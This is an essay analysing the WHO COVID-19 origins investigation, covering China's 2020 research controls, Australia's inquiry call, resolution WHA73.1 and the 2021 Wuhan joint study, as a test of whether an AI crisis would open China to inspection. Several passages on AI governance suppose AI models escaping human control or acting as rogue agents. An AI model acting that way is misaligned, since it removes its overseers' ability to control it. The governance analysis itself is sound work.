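# The COVID-19 Origins Investigation and Whether an AI Crisis Would Make China Accept International Inquiry

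## The claim that a crisis would open China to inspection

The COVID-19 origins investigation was the World Health Organization (WHO)'s attempt to find out how the virus SARS-CoV-2 first infected people. It bears on whether the Chinese government would let outsiders investigate if an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused a disaster bad enough to frighten governments. In January and February 2021, an international team and a Chinese team carried out a joint study in Wuhan under WHO. That July, WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories and markets in the city, and Beijing refused it.

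By then the pandemic had killed millions of people. If a crisis on that scale could not secure an audit, anyone who hopes an AI crisis would do so needs to explain why. But a single refusal doesn't prove that it wouldn't. Beijing might have refused such a request with or without a crisis, or it might have accepted one from a different sender on different terms. Scientists and governments still dispute where the virus came from, but researchers can study who got access to what without settling that question.

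### The general claim

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, sets out the hopeful view in full. It starts with the obstacles. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot currently accept any verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a government that regards AI as a strategic asset will guard them.

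Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break this deadlock. Their examples include cascading AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, and a model that escapes human control. In such a crisis, leaders have less time to decide, the people who normally block an agreement lose some of their power to do so, and coordination starts to look like the solution. Their precedents include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. They don't claim that crises reliably produce good rules, and they warn that the opportunity is brief because attention moves on and the old interests regroup.

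Most of this evidence concerns rule-making, and countries can evidently agree on new rules after a crisis without letting investigators into the place where it began. Basel III sets capital requirements for banks, and governments could agree to it without letting foreigners establish who had caused the crash. Another of the paper's cases is WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and that officials later attributed to a group linked to North Korea. Wilkinson and colleagues list the gains as a stronger British system for cyber emergencies and clearer norms about attacks on hospitals, neither of which required North Korea to open anything to inspection. Even COVID-19 produced a treaty of sorts, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in 2025, some four years after Beijing had turned down the second phase of the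 origins investigation.

Wilkinson and colleagues are gloomier about COVID-19 than their paper's headline suggests. They treat the pandemic as the failure that AI governance must avoid, and they think a crisis is least likely to produce anything useful when its origins are contested, when expertise has become political, or when governments can blame specific actors. They see the best prospects in crises that have a clear cause and hurt all the major powers alike. An AI accident that foreign governments traced to a Chinese laboratory would look much more like COVID-19 than like the 2008 financial crisis. With these exceptions, the paper's general claim gives little reason to expect China to accept inspection in the case where inspection would matter most.

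Writers on AI governance often call the hoped-for event a "warning shot", meaning something serious enough to make future dangers vivid to policymakers and short of a global catastrophe. The history of past warning shots supports a more cautious expectation. Where a shock did lead to an international agreement, five conditions tended to be in place:

- an institution with technical expertise and enough standing to bring governments together;
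- clear evidence of what had caused the harm;
- damage that crossed borders;
- political interests that pointed in roughly the same direction;
- a workable solution that someone had already prepared.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did not meet the third condition. It released very little radiation, American regulators could fix the failures domestically, and no treaty followed. Ozone depletion eventually met all five conditions. Scientists published their warning in 1974, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol only in 1987. By then the United Nations had a negotiating framework ready and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. COVID-19 caused extensive harm across borders and an international institution was in place, but there was no agreed cause, and Washington and Beijing were already at odds when the pandemic began.

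This is a rough pattern from a handful of famous cases, and the conditions overlap. It also describes agreements and doesn't show whether countries would grant access. Under the second condition, clear evidence of the cause makes cooperation easier, but investigators need cooperation to find the cause. Chernobyl avoided this problem because other countries could trace the fallout to a reactor. An AI failure might leave no such trail. The fault could lie with the model, the company that deployed it or someone who attacked it, and the records needed to tell which may be stored on servers in one country.

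### Who applies the claim to China

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, comes closest to making this claim about China. It describes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The commentary predicts that China "would have a strong incentive to agree" if advanced AI destabilised society badly enough and the United States slowed its own development and offered a reciprocal audit.

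The case for that prediction rests on incentives. Mass unemployment, terrorists with new weapons and rogue AI agents would threaten both countries whichever of them built the system, so each would want to know that the other was not being reckless. AI Frontiers argues that refusing inspection would also keep less secret than it seems to, because staff, bribed insiders and hackers already take secrets out of AI companies, and large computing projects are hard to hide from anyone who tracks chips and electricity. The precedent offered is the end of the Cold War, when American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads.

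Wilkinson and colleagues would presumably answer that Beijing doesn't see it that way. Both could be right, since governments often guard things that are already leaking. The larger problem with applying the argument to an accident is that its assumptions are so favorable. The harm is shared, the United States moves first, the inspections run in both directions, and nobody is accused. By contrast, WHO's second phase would have sent investigators to one country to look into one event.

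The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, made a weaker claim in September 2026. It saw signs of an opening for talks between Washington and Beijing on losing control of AI models, and it argued that recent incidents with rogue AI systems made those talks urgent, but it warned against expecting a treaty from them. Neither it nor AI Frontiers argues that China would admit investigators after an accident of its own. Proponents of the general claim have not defended this application of it in detail.

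How much a crisis could change depends on what holds Beijing back now, and observers disagree about that. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, says that Chinese companies and policymakers think AI that could improve itself beyond human control is still a long way off. He asks why they would agree to slow down if they don't believe a crisis is imminent. On his account, a crisis might convince them that the danger is close. According to a column carried by Jewish World Review in the same month, Chinese officials already take the risks seriously, and the difficulty is persuading them that AI safety is not another name for holding China back.

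There is evidence for the second view. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Xi Jinping himself warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the network that China's government nonetheless sees calls for a slower pace as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Its attitude to an inquiry might differ from its attitude to a slowdown. But if suspicion of American motives is the obstacle, a disaster would do little to remove it, because the United States would be demanding inspection just when it had the most to gain from findings that embarrassed China.

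### How a crisis could soften a state, or harden it

The argument is that once a danger officials had thought remote killed people or shut down a power grid, they would make it a top priority. Refusing inspection would also become harder. Other governments, which had hardly minded before, would assume the worst about a state that refused, and they might restrict travel or trade until it agreed. Its own citizens would want to know whether the same thing would happen again. Decisions would also become more centralized, so a leader who wanted to open up could overrule a ministry or company that preferred to keep quiet. If a respected institution had an offer ready, accepting it would then be easier than refusing. Chatham House makes a modest version of this point about monitoring AI companies, saying that if a crisis exposes the harm done by opacity, stronger requirements "may become acceptable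 in time".

If the main effect of a crisis is to soften a state's resistance to inspection, access should increase after the event, and increase more after a worse one. Concessions should come early, while the shock is recent. A state that holds out should face visible consequences and then concede.

Hardening starts when a state is implicated, meaning that an inquiry may find its own officials, institutions or companies at fault. Such a finding could bring compensation claims from abroad and end careers at home. A government that has told its citizens it handled an emergency well also risks its standing with them if it hosts a team that may report the opposite. The officials who mishandled the first days often hold the records.

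Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley made a related argument about China in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2023. Their think tank, CNAS (2023), introduced the article by noting that Beijing's haste had invited disaster before. Kelley expanded on the argument in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, where she described to the newsletter editor Joe Webster a habit of "state-induced disaster amnesia" that serves to avoid public backlash. She cited people whom the authorities harassed, detained or discredited after they raised the alarm over HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in Wuhan. This pattern fits the hardening account well, but it concerns silence towards the Chinese public. A government that hides an accident from its own people may still behave differently once foreigners know of it and start to ask questions. Drexel and Kelley were also advocates of tighter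 limits on China's access to advanced chips, and they wrote in 2023, when China's AI industry was much further from the frontier.

Rivals can also use whatever investigators find to justify sanctions, win over other governments or gloat, and investigators may see sensitive things unrelated to the accident. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, leading Chinese military writers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe that Soviet concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. An official who has learned that lesson will not see an invitation to foreign inspectors as neutral fact-finding. Refusing once may also make further refusals more likely, since a government that has turned down one request can look guilty if it grants the next.

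The hardening account predicts that a state will allow less access the more blame it faces. An implicated state should therefore open less than a bystander to the same event. It should cooperate less as the questions move from how such accidents happen to a particular building or official. It should also cooperate less as the death toll rises, because its liability and embarrassment grow. It might still sign new rules with some enthusiasm, because it can accept rules for the future without being blamed for the past.

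A more severe crisis strengthens both mechanisms, so severity alone cannot settle which will have the stronger effect. Comparing implicated states with bystanders, or one stage of a crisis with another, is more informative. Where an AI accident happened would therefore matter a great deal. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, American experts stress that the consequences would cross borders even if the first serious incident happened in the United States. After an accident there, Beijing would be a bystander with strong reasons to want answers, and its support for an inquiry would reveal little about what it would allow in China.

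### Inquiry, verification and the levels of access

In an inquiry, people from outside the government concerned investigate one past event. Verification is a continuing check that a state is keeping an agreement, and it can begin without an accident. This difference affects what a government risks by agreeing to each. A government accepts verification in advance, usually alongside other states on the same terms, and can prepare for the inspectors. A request for an inquiry comes after something has gone wrong, when the government may know, or fear, what the investigators will find.

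China does accept some verification. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, in a discussion of how AI treaties might fail, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out treaty-based inspections in China and works there alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies. Those inspections belong to a standing treaty system, however, and are not used to determine who was at fault for a disaster. The whole-lab scheme is also verification, while WHO's second phase was part of an inquiry, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

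WHO cannot compel a government to accept either kind of examination. Its authority in an outbreak comes mainly from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report health emergencies to it. Under the version in force in 2020 and 2021, WHO could ask a government to verify a report of an outbreak, and the government had to give an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO could then offer to help assess the danger, including on site. If the government declined, WHO could keep urging it to accept and, if the risk was grave enough, share what it knew with other states, but it could not enter the country without consent. Wilkinson and colleagues count WHO's lack of enforcement mechanisms among the reasons it could not take charge of the response to COVID-19.

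WHO therefore had to negotiate for whatever it got in Wuhan. The most important document in such a negotiation is the terms of reference, which sets what an inquiry may study, who does the work and who controls the data. Two inquiries can both be called international but differ greatly in what outsiders may see. A five-level scale makes the cases easier to compare.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the host state keeps |
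|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Tables, reports or briefings that the host has written | The records and all the analysis |
| A jointly run study | A share in the design, the discussion and the conclusions | Usually the collection of data, and a say over the findings |
| Raw data | Original records, such as anonymised data on each patient | The choice of which records exist for outsiders to request |
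| An independent choice of what to examine | The right to pick sites, samples, files and witnesses | Limits that the terms of reference set in advance |
| An audit of a facility | A systematic check of one site's records, stores, safety practice and staff | Little, at that site |

States do not always accept these levels in order. A government may show visitors round a laboratory but withhold the raw data on the first patients. Even the tour is not an audit, since the hosts decide what visitors see. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept third-party access to model weights and training, which belongs near the top of the scale. An AI inquiry that relied on summaries from the company involved would require much less of Beijing, but it would also find out much less.

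### What a refusal has to be compared with

A state hardens when it grants less access than before and softens when it grants more, so a single answer shows neither. If a government kept inspectors out both before and after a crisis, that counts against the hopeful view but doesn't show that the crisis made anything worse. China's baseline on arms control was low, since CFR describes a longstanding refusal to agree to substantive measures with the United States. Against that baseline, the refusal of July 2021 is unsurprising. Civil nuclear inspections give a higher baseline, which makes the refusal look more like a reaction to the particular request.

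The size of the request also matters, because WHO asked for more in July 2021 than it had received in January. A government that agrees to a jointly run study and later refuses an audit may not have changed its mind, since it might have refused the audit in January too. It would be better evidence of hardening if the government withdrew something it had already given, or refused a request no larger than one it had granted before. Officials' explanations also help if the officials cite something that happened between the two decisions.

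Many facilities had received no audit request from a foreign body before the crisis, so there is no earlier answer to compare. The baseline then has to come from earlier outbreaks, other industries or the first weeks of the crisis. Associated Press reporters, whose investigation appeared in 2024 as ABC News' *Toxic*, found that within weeks of the outbreak's start Beijing had halted any serious attempt, by Chinese or foreign scientists, to trace the virus, even while it declared its support for open scientific inquiry. If they are right, China restricted access early, partially reopened it for the 2021 joint study, and restricted it again with its refusal that July. Such an early freeze would also count against any account in which Beijing restricted access in response to foreign accusations.

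## Early 2020: research controls, Australia's call and the Assembly resolution

The Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic on 19 April 2020. By then, Chinese authorities had kept two WHO missions out of Wuhan's Huanan market, where many of the first known cases had appeared. China's cabinet, the State Council, had also taken control of what scientists could publish about the virus. China denounced the call. A month later, at the annual meeting of WHO's member states, the World Health Assembly, it co-sponsored a resolution asking WHO to help find the virus's animal source.

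### What China showed WHO's visitors

Some information about the market did come out in January. Researchers from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) took 585 samples there from door handles, sewage and the floor. By late January state media had reported that 33 were positive, and officials told WHO that most of the positives clustered where vendors traded in wildlife. *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation, reports these details (Kang, Cheng and McNeil, 2020). The disclosures were only summaries on the scale of access, but they bore directly on where the virus came from.

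According to the Associated Press's 2024 investigation, the first restriction came on 6 January, when health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist who had sequenced the virus, and barred other researchers from working with him. The day before, he had urged the health authorities to act. AP obtained an email in which Zhang wrote that officials "used their official power against me and our colleagues". According to other reports, the laboratory closed briefly after he published the sequence. Zhang declined to discuss the closure with AP in 2020. No foreign government had demanded an inquiry by either date.

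WHO's first delegation visited Wuhan for two days from 20 January. It saw the airport, a hospital and the provincial disease control centre with its high-security laboratory, according to WHO's *Mission summary* (2020). AP found that China did not approve a visit to the market, and WHO's representative in China told colleagues privately that questions about the virus's origins had gone unanswered.

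The larger WHO-China joint mission ran from 16 to 24 February. Bruce Aylward of WHO and Liang Wannian, a senior Chinese health official, led 25 experts from WHO, China and seven other countries. They visited Beijing and three provinces. Their report, WHO (2020), lists hospitals, transport hubs, research institutions and an unnamed wet market among the sites. The goal was to help China and other countries plan their next steps against the outbreak. The experts based their findings on official reports, discussions with Chinese teams and what they saw on site.

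The mission mostly recorded China's own work on origins. Chinese teams were investigating the earliest patients, taking samples at the Huanan market and other markets, and collecting records of the wildlife sold at Huanan and where the animals went after it closed. The visitors received summaries of this work. They recommended "rigorous investigation of the animal-human interface" but did none of it themselves.

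AP reports that WHO opened negotiations for the visit with the virus's origins in mind, but China's foreign ministry decided the terms. China refused a visa to Peter Ben Embarek, then WHO's top expert on animal viruses. Nearly every item on the origins search had been removed from a draft agenda that AP obtained, and Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, was not on the schedule. Most of the delegation could not enter Wuhan, which was under lockdown. The few who did visited a hospital, a temporary hospital in a sports centre and the provincial disease control centre, according to the National Health Commission's *The China-WHO joint expert mission on COVID-19 visits Wuhan* (2020). They had no access to the Huanan market or to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which experimented on dangerous viruses and had already attracted suspicion.

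The emergency may explain some of this. China reported 2,478 new cases on the first day of the advance team's work, and hospital planning may well have seemed more urgent than tracing animals. The lockdown was also a good reason to send only a few people into the city. It is harder to see why the emergency would have required China to keep out the animal virus expert.

AP reports that Liang also lobbied the WHO scientists on the train to praise China's response, and that Aylward thought a new section of the report was the best way to do so. Colleagues found the section so flattering that they suggested he tone it down. WHO may have hoped that praising China first would earn it better access later.

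### The controls on research

On 24 February, the joint mission's last day, a China CDC laboratory introduced new approvals for publication, citing "important instructions" from Xi Jinping. Other notices barred the agency's staff from sharing data or specimens related to the virus with outsiders. On 2 March state media reported that Xi had emphasised "coordination" of coronavirus research. The next day the State Council put all publication on COVID-19 under a special task force. Its order covered every university, company and medical or research institution. Under the order, propaganda teams were to "guide publication", and anyone who published without permission and caused "serious adverse social impact" would be held accountable.

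Kang and colleagues obtained the order, which the State Council had marked as not for release, from leaked government documents. They plausibly trace the controls to a February paper in which two Chinese scientists suggested, without concrete evidence, that the virus might have leaked from a laboratory near the market. The paper soon disappeared from the internet, and the controls followed. The 2024 investigation adds a leaked directive in which the Communist Party's Publicity Department told the media not to report on the virus's origins without permission.

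The documents are good evidence that the controls existed and that top officials ordered them. The controls' effect is harder to measure. AP found that few papers came out once they were in place. A China CDC researcher went back to the market nearly 20 times over the following months and collected some 2,000 samples, but the authorities had released nothing about their contents by the end of 2020. Chinese hospitals had also stored samples from patients with flu-like symptoms, which scientists could retest for the virus. Chinese scientists had published results for 520 of the 330,000 such samples collected in 2019.

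Some Chinese scientists told AP that colleagues had published little because they had found little. Zhang, who had a state grant to look for the virus's origins, said he had heard of no special restrictions and that his papers went through only routine scientific review. A former deputy director of China CDC, speaking anonymously, called the rules political. Zhang had reasons to be careful, and the former official's claim cannot be checked. But the order gave political officials a veto over research that had previously moved faster, which tightened control even if they seldom used it. The United States also reduced cooperation. In April Donald Trump shelved an American-funded project to identify dangerous animal diseases in China and Southeast Asia, which cut ties between American and Chinese scientists.

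### Blame before the accusations

The State Council's order came nearly seven weeks before Australia's call, so the call cannot have caused it. According to AP, the order also came before Trump began publicly blaming China. He began doing so after a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson repeated a false claim that the American military created the virus.

But foreign suspicion had started earlier. By the first half of February, some right-wing American politicians were talking about a laboratory leak. On 9 February James LeDuc, who ran a laboratory in Texas, warned a colleague in Wuhan that US officials had already approached him, and he advised the colleague to get any documentation ready. Officials in Beijing could foresee accusations, so the controls of late February may have been a response to them. Only the closure of Zhang's laboratory came early enough to make that explanation unlikely.

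Officials also had reasons at home to fear blame. Many Chinese were angry at their government, and in February Xi complained publicly of cadres who had "performed poorly". The government opened investigations into senior health officials, and people familiar with the investigations told AP that officials were encouraging staff to report colleagues who had mishandled the outbreak. Local officials remembered the sackings after SARS in 2003. AP reported that when foreign criticism grew, Beijing declared its response a success and closed the investigations with few job losses. A public health expert in contact with Chinese health officials told AP that real reforms would have meant "admitting fault".

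In *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, a study of how Beijing handled the outbreak at home, Swaine (2020) concluded that the central government had punished only local officials, apparently to deflect blame from the top. But he found no clear proof in open sources for the more extreme charge that officials deliberately covered up an outbreak they knew was deadly and highly contagious. He described a bureaucracy that often valued politics over expertise and suppressed unauthorised communication by reflex.

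The authorities released results from the market in January and scientists published a burst of papers in February, so Beijing tightened its control only later, as the subject became more dangerous to it. Fear of blame explains this tightening better than habit alone, though habit fits part of the sequence. If habit explained everything, the crisis would have changed little, because Beijing would have restricted any sensitive subject in the same way. It is unclear whether officials were more afraid of foreign governments or of their own public and superiors.

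### Australia's call and Beijing's reply

On 19 April, Australian Foreign Minister Marise Payne called for "an independent review mechanism to examine the development of this epidemic" in her *Interview with David Speers, ABC Insiders* (2020). She wanted transparency from all the key countries, and "from China most certainly". AFP's *Australia calls for independent probe into global virus response* (2020) reported that Australia would "insist" on a review that included China's early response in Wuhan and WHO's handling of the crisis. Within days, Prime Minister Scott Morrison went further and suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors.

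Australia then lobbied other governments for support. The opposition also backed an inquiry, but its foreign affairs spokesperson said in *Doorstop* (Wong, 2020) that it would have been better to gain some of that support before the announcement, as diplomats usually do.

The Chinese foreign ministry objected that it was "highly irresponsible to resort to politically motivated suspicion and accusation" while the virus was still spreading, in a statement quoted in Western Sydney University's *Who Would Be a Chinese Ambassador?*. In an interview with the *Australian Financial Review* on 26 April, China's ambassador in Canberra, Cheng Jingye, warned that Chinese tourists might have second thoughts about visiting Australia and that ordinary people might ask why they should drink Australian wine or eat Australian beef. Rappler reported that he also raised the prospect of fewer Chinese students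 at Australian universities.

Cheng explained Chinese anger by accusing Australia of "teaming up" with the US government in a political campaign against China (Jenkins, 2020, *Frances Adamson called Chinese ambassador over suggestions public would boycott Australia*). When the head of Australia's foreign ministry telephoned him about the interview, he rejected her concern, and CGTN's *Chinese envoy calls on Australia to stop political games* (2020) repeated his description of the proposal as a political manoeuvre.

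### Did the call cause the trade measures?

On 12 May China suspended beef imports from four Australian abattoirs, citing faults in labels and health certificates. On 18 May, the day the Assembly met, China announced duties totalling 80.5 per cent on Australian barley, made up of 73.6 per cent against dumping and 6.9 per cent against subsidies. In November it imposed provisional duties of 107 to 212 per cent on Australian wine.

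Many Australians saw this as punishment. Reuters reported that in April, before any of the measures took effect, Payne had warned against "economic coercion". On the morning after the Assembly's vote, Lane's first question to Payne, the Foreign Minister, was whether Australian farmers were "collateral damage" (*Interview with Sabra Lane*, 2020).

Beijing denied the accusation of coercion. China Daily's editorial *Coercion claim divorced from reality* (2020) said Cheng had "merely pointed out" how the Chinese public might react to a politically motivated inquiry. In a speech that Bloomberg covered in 2021, Cheng called the accusation "ridiculous and irrelevant". He blamed bad relations on Australian decisions, including the cancellation of agreements between the state of Victoria and China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

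The evidence differs by product. China had opened its barley investigation in November 2018, and World Trade Organization rules limit such investigations to 18 months, so a decision was due that week regardless of what Payne said. The deadline explains the date but not the size of the duties. The beef suspension came just over two weeks after Cheng had named beef, and no such deadline accounts for it. He had also named wine, but by November the two governments had quarrelled over many other issues.

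Australia's call for an inquiry probably made China treat Australian exports more harshly, though no public document ties a particular measure to it. The threat may have mattered to other governments as much as the duties did. Australia faced penalties after it asked for an inquiry, whereas the hopeful account of crises is that a state will face them for resisting inspection.

### How the resolution took shape

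Four days before Payne's interview, the EU had begun a quieter process with a draft resolution. The European Union's *EU proposal for a CONSOLIDATED zero draft on a WHA73* (2020) asked WHO to plan an evaluation of lessons from the international response, but it had no clause on where the virus came from. The World Health Assembly's *Chair proposal for a CONSOLIDATED zero draft on a WHA73* (2020), dated 4 May, added an origins clause, which negotiators had rewritten by the time of the World Health Assembly's *Draft Resolution on a WHA73* (2020), dated 12 May. Member states adopted the final version, WHA73.1, by consensus on 19 May as the World Health Assembly's *COVID-19 response* (2020).

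| Text | Task on the origin of the virus | Start of the separate evaluation | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | None | "at the earliest appropriate moment" | An EU proposal |
| 4 May | Identify "the source of the virus" and "collect evidence" | "as soon as possible" | EU and four other countries |
| 12 May | Identify "the zoonotic source", including through "scientific and collaborative field missions" | "at the earliest appropriate moment" | Australia has joined |
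| 19 May | As on 12 May | As on 12 May | More than 130 countries, with both Australia and China |

"Zoonotic" means that a disease passes from animals to people. Adding the word narrowed WHO's task from finding a source of any kind to finding an animal source. The change was smaller than it looks, because the joint mission had already called the virus zoonotic in February and the 4 May draft had mentioned intermediate hosts, the animals that might have carried the virus from bats to people. The word also did not rule out a laboratory leak, since a leaked virus collected from bats would still have an animal source. But a government that wanted to keep investigators out of a laboratory could now say that nothing in the mandate required them to visit one.

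The drafts do not show who requested each change, so the changes cannot all be attributed to Beijing. The looser timetable for the evaluation restored the EU's original wording. One change made the text stricter. The 4 May draft included a request for countries to give WHO timely information, and by 12 May that information also had to be accurate and "sufficiently detailed". Negotiators also weakened the request that countries share data and materials by adding "as appropriate".

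China probably joined the draft resolution's sponsors late. It is missing from the sponsor list in one World Health Assembly copy of the draft, dated 18 May, but appears in a longer Assembly list of the same date. Devex reported that Xi told the Assembly that day that China supported a comprehensive review once the pandemic was under control.

The final resolution does not mention China, Wuhan or laboratories. It gives WHO no right to raw data or to choose which sites to visit, and it sets no date for a mission and no penalty for refusing one. The "impartial, independent and comprehensive" evaluation it calls for covers the international response that WHO had coordinated. The search for the source is in a separate paragraph, under which WHO was to work with countries and with the international agencies for animal health and for food.

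Both governments could therefore claim success. Payne said the resolution offered a path to an independent review, and it did for the response to the pandemic. The Chinese foreign ministry said all the clauses were in line with China's position and warned against reading them one-sidedly, The Kashmir Monitor reported. On the virus's origins, China had agreed to a search for an animal source, carried out with its cooperation.

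### Wording, sponsor or control

This was a small softening of China's position. In February, Chinese officials had removed the virus's origins from the joint mission's agenda; three months later, their government endorsed field missions to study them. Relations with Australia and the United States had grown much worse in between, so foreign accusations did not simply make Beijing refuse everything. But China had agreed to these missions only in principle and had not yet admitted one.

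The resolution's wording must have helped win China's support. Payne had asked for transparency from China and a review of how the epidemic developed, which meant examining what officials did in December and January. The resolution instead directed investigators towards animals, and a government can more easily endorse a search for an infected animal than an examination of its own conduct.

Cheng's complaints suggest that China also cared who sponsored the proposal. A proposal from a close American ally looked to Beijing like part of an American campaign, while the EU had opened its draft to others before anyone turned it into a confrontation. Australia was a sponsor of the text by 12 May, and China still joined it. Beijing could evidently accept Australia as one of many sponsors, even if it would not accept Australia leading the effort.

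The number of sponsors may partly explain why China backed the resolution. By 18 May they included Russia and the African Group, so refusing would have meant opposing governments whose support China wanted. This part of the episode best supports the hopeful view, because a shared disaster had produced a coalition that was awkward to resist. The text also required little of China, which made it easy for China to join the coalition.

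Australia's call and the Assembly resolution differed most in who would control the inquiry. Payne wanted an independent review, and Morrison's comparison with weapons inspectors implied that investigators could enter a country without its permission. Under WHA73.1, any mission to China still needed Beijing's consent, and the word "collaborative" meant that Chinese scientists would share in the work. Beijing could also settle the details later, which it did in the terms of reference it agreed with WHO in July 2020.

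The wording, the sponsors and the degree of control all changed within the same month, so the events of 2020 cannot show how much each affected China's response. China's refusal in July 2021 gives some further evidence, because the request came from WHO, the organisation China had chosen to work with. An unfriendly sponsor therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The request also included the audits that WHA73.1 had left out.

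## The joint study in Wuhan, January to March 2021

The joint study gave foreign scientists more access in Wuhan than any earlier visitors had. They entered the Huanan market, met staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and reviewed hospital and genetic data with Chinese colleagues. But they did not get full records on the first known patients or audit a laboratory. The terms that WHO and China had agreed on six months earlier made both outcomes likely.

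### The terms of reference

The terms of reference, WHO (2020), are dated 31 July 2020. A WHO advance team had travelled to China that month to agree on how to proceed. The terms split the work into Phase 1, a set of short-term studies of how the virus began to circulate in Wuhan, and Phase 2, longer-term studies that might take place elsewhere in China, in neighbouring countries or further away.

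Phase 1 was mostly fieldwork. Researchers would review hospital records, disease surveillance and death registers from late 2019, interview the earliest patients and test stored blood for antibodies. They would also list the products sold at the Huanan market and trace where they came from. The international team had a narrow role in these tasks, though no clause explicitly assigned them to Chinese teams. It would help design the studies, exchange findings, visit China "at an appropriate time" and contribute to Phase 1 "where needed".

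WHO and China expected Chinese researchers to have finished some of the work before the international team started, and they agreed that the study would "augment, rather than duplicate" existing efforts. Under these terms, Chinese researchers would collect most of the data and the international team would join them for the analysis. Repeating someone's work is the usual way to check it, though the agreement not to do so may have been meant only to avoid waste, and it would be unremarkable between scientists who trust each other.

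The final draft has no clause on who would hold the data or how the two sides would agree on their findings. The lack of a clause on the data favoured China, which already held the data and had put research on the virus under political control in March 2020. China also gained a say over the international team, since both parties had to agree on its final membership.

The two sides promised an open-minded approach, "not excluding any hypothesis", but the only starting possibilities they listed were an infected traveller, an infected animal and, less probably, a contaminated product. They did not list a laboratory accident, although they included laboratory workers among the groups whose stored blood might be worth testing. The terms also stated that an epidemic may start somewhere other than where doctors first detect it. This is sound epidemiology, and it also suited the Chinese government,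 whose spokesperson had already suggested that the American military might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

### Choosing the team and getting it into China

WHO advertised for experts through its outbreak response network on 17 August 2020. It assessed the applicants and governments' nominees in September, and sent Beijing a list of ten on 30 September. China replied on 15 October that it had no objection. The joint report, WHO (2021), gives these dates and lists the ten experts' countries: Australia, Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Sudan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam. Seven more people from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health brought the international side to 17, the same number as the Chinese side.

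Peter Ben Embarek of WHO led the international team. His Chinese counterpart was Liang Wannian, who had co-led the joint mission of February 2020. WHO had looked for epidemiologists, data scientists, veterinary and food safety experts, and laboratory scientists who knew about diagnosis and antibodies. Its list of required skills did not include inspecting laboratories or investigating accidents in them.

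One member, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation that had funded and worked on bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest, though few outsiders knew that research as well as he did. WHO assessed the interests members had declared and found that none interfered with the independence of the work. Members also had to sign a confidentiality undertaking.

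The terms of reference did not include rules for agreeing on findings, which emerged once the work began. Every member had equal status, and the team made all its decisions jointly. Its workplan, in the annexes to the joint report (WHO, 2021), required the entire team to review and endorse all outputs. In effect, the Chinese and international scientists could each keep anything they rejected out of the report, but the Chinese side had less to lose from a report that left things out.

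The two teams met online from October to December, and the visitors expected to travel in early January. On 5 January WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he was "very disappointed" because two members had already set out and Chinese officials had still not finalised permission for the team to enter. The team arrived on 14 January, almost eight months after WHA73.1 and over a year after the first known cases. The last delay mattered little compared with this longer wait, during which antibodies faded and witnesses forgot details.

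The visiting scientists then spent the first two weeks of their four-week visit in quarantine, working with Chinese colleagues only by video. They remained under health monitoring for the next two weeks, so the two sides planned and agreed every visit, meeting and interview in advance, and the scientists could not turn up anywhere unannounced. They had less than two weeks of work in person before they presented their findings on 9 February. China quarantined other arrivals too, so there is no need to suspect a pretext.

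### The first patients

Chinese researchers had done much of Phase 1 before the international team arrived. According to WHO's report, they had collected and cleaned data, reviewed clinical records, interviewed and tested patients, and run preparatory analyses. The market sampling had ended in March 2020. The international team still arrived with a long list of requests. WHO's annexes show that it wanted the raw interview data from early patients and a line list (a table with one row per patient) of possible earlier cases. It also asked about sick leave among hospital staff and workers at Wuhan's main research laboratories.

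The largest exercise was a search for cases that doctors had missed. Staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan went through their records for 1 October to 10 December 2019 and found 76,253 episodes of fever, flu-like illness, acute respiratory illness or unexplained pneumonia. Clinicians at those institutions judged that 92 of these might have been COVID-19, but an outside panel of doctors rejected all 92. Researchers obtained blood from 67 of the patients in January 2021, and every sample tested negative for antibodies to the virus.

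The visitors influenced this search through the joint workplan, which extended it back to October. But they did not choose the 92 cases, and they doubted the method. Fewer than one in 800 episodes had passed the first review, and the team thought that strict criteria might have excluded milder cases. It also warned that a negative antibody test more than a year after an illness could not rule out infection. The joint report concluded that substantial spread in October and November was unlikely, and it recommended re-examining how the hospitals had selected the cases. The conclusion about spread seems fair, but it does not prove that the virus was absent.

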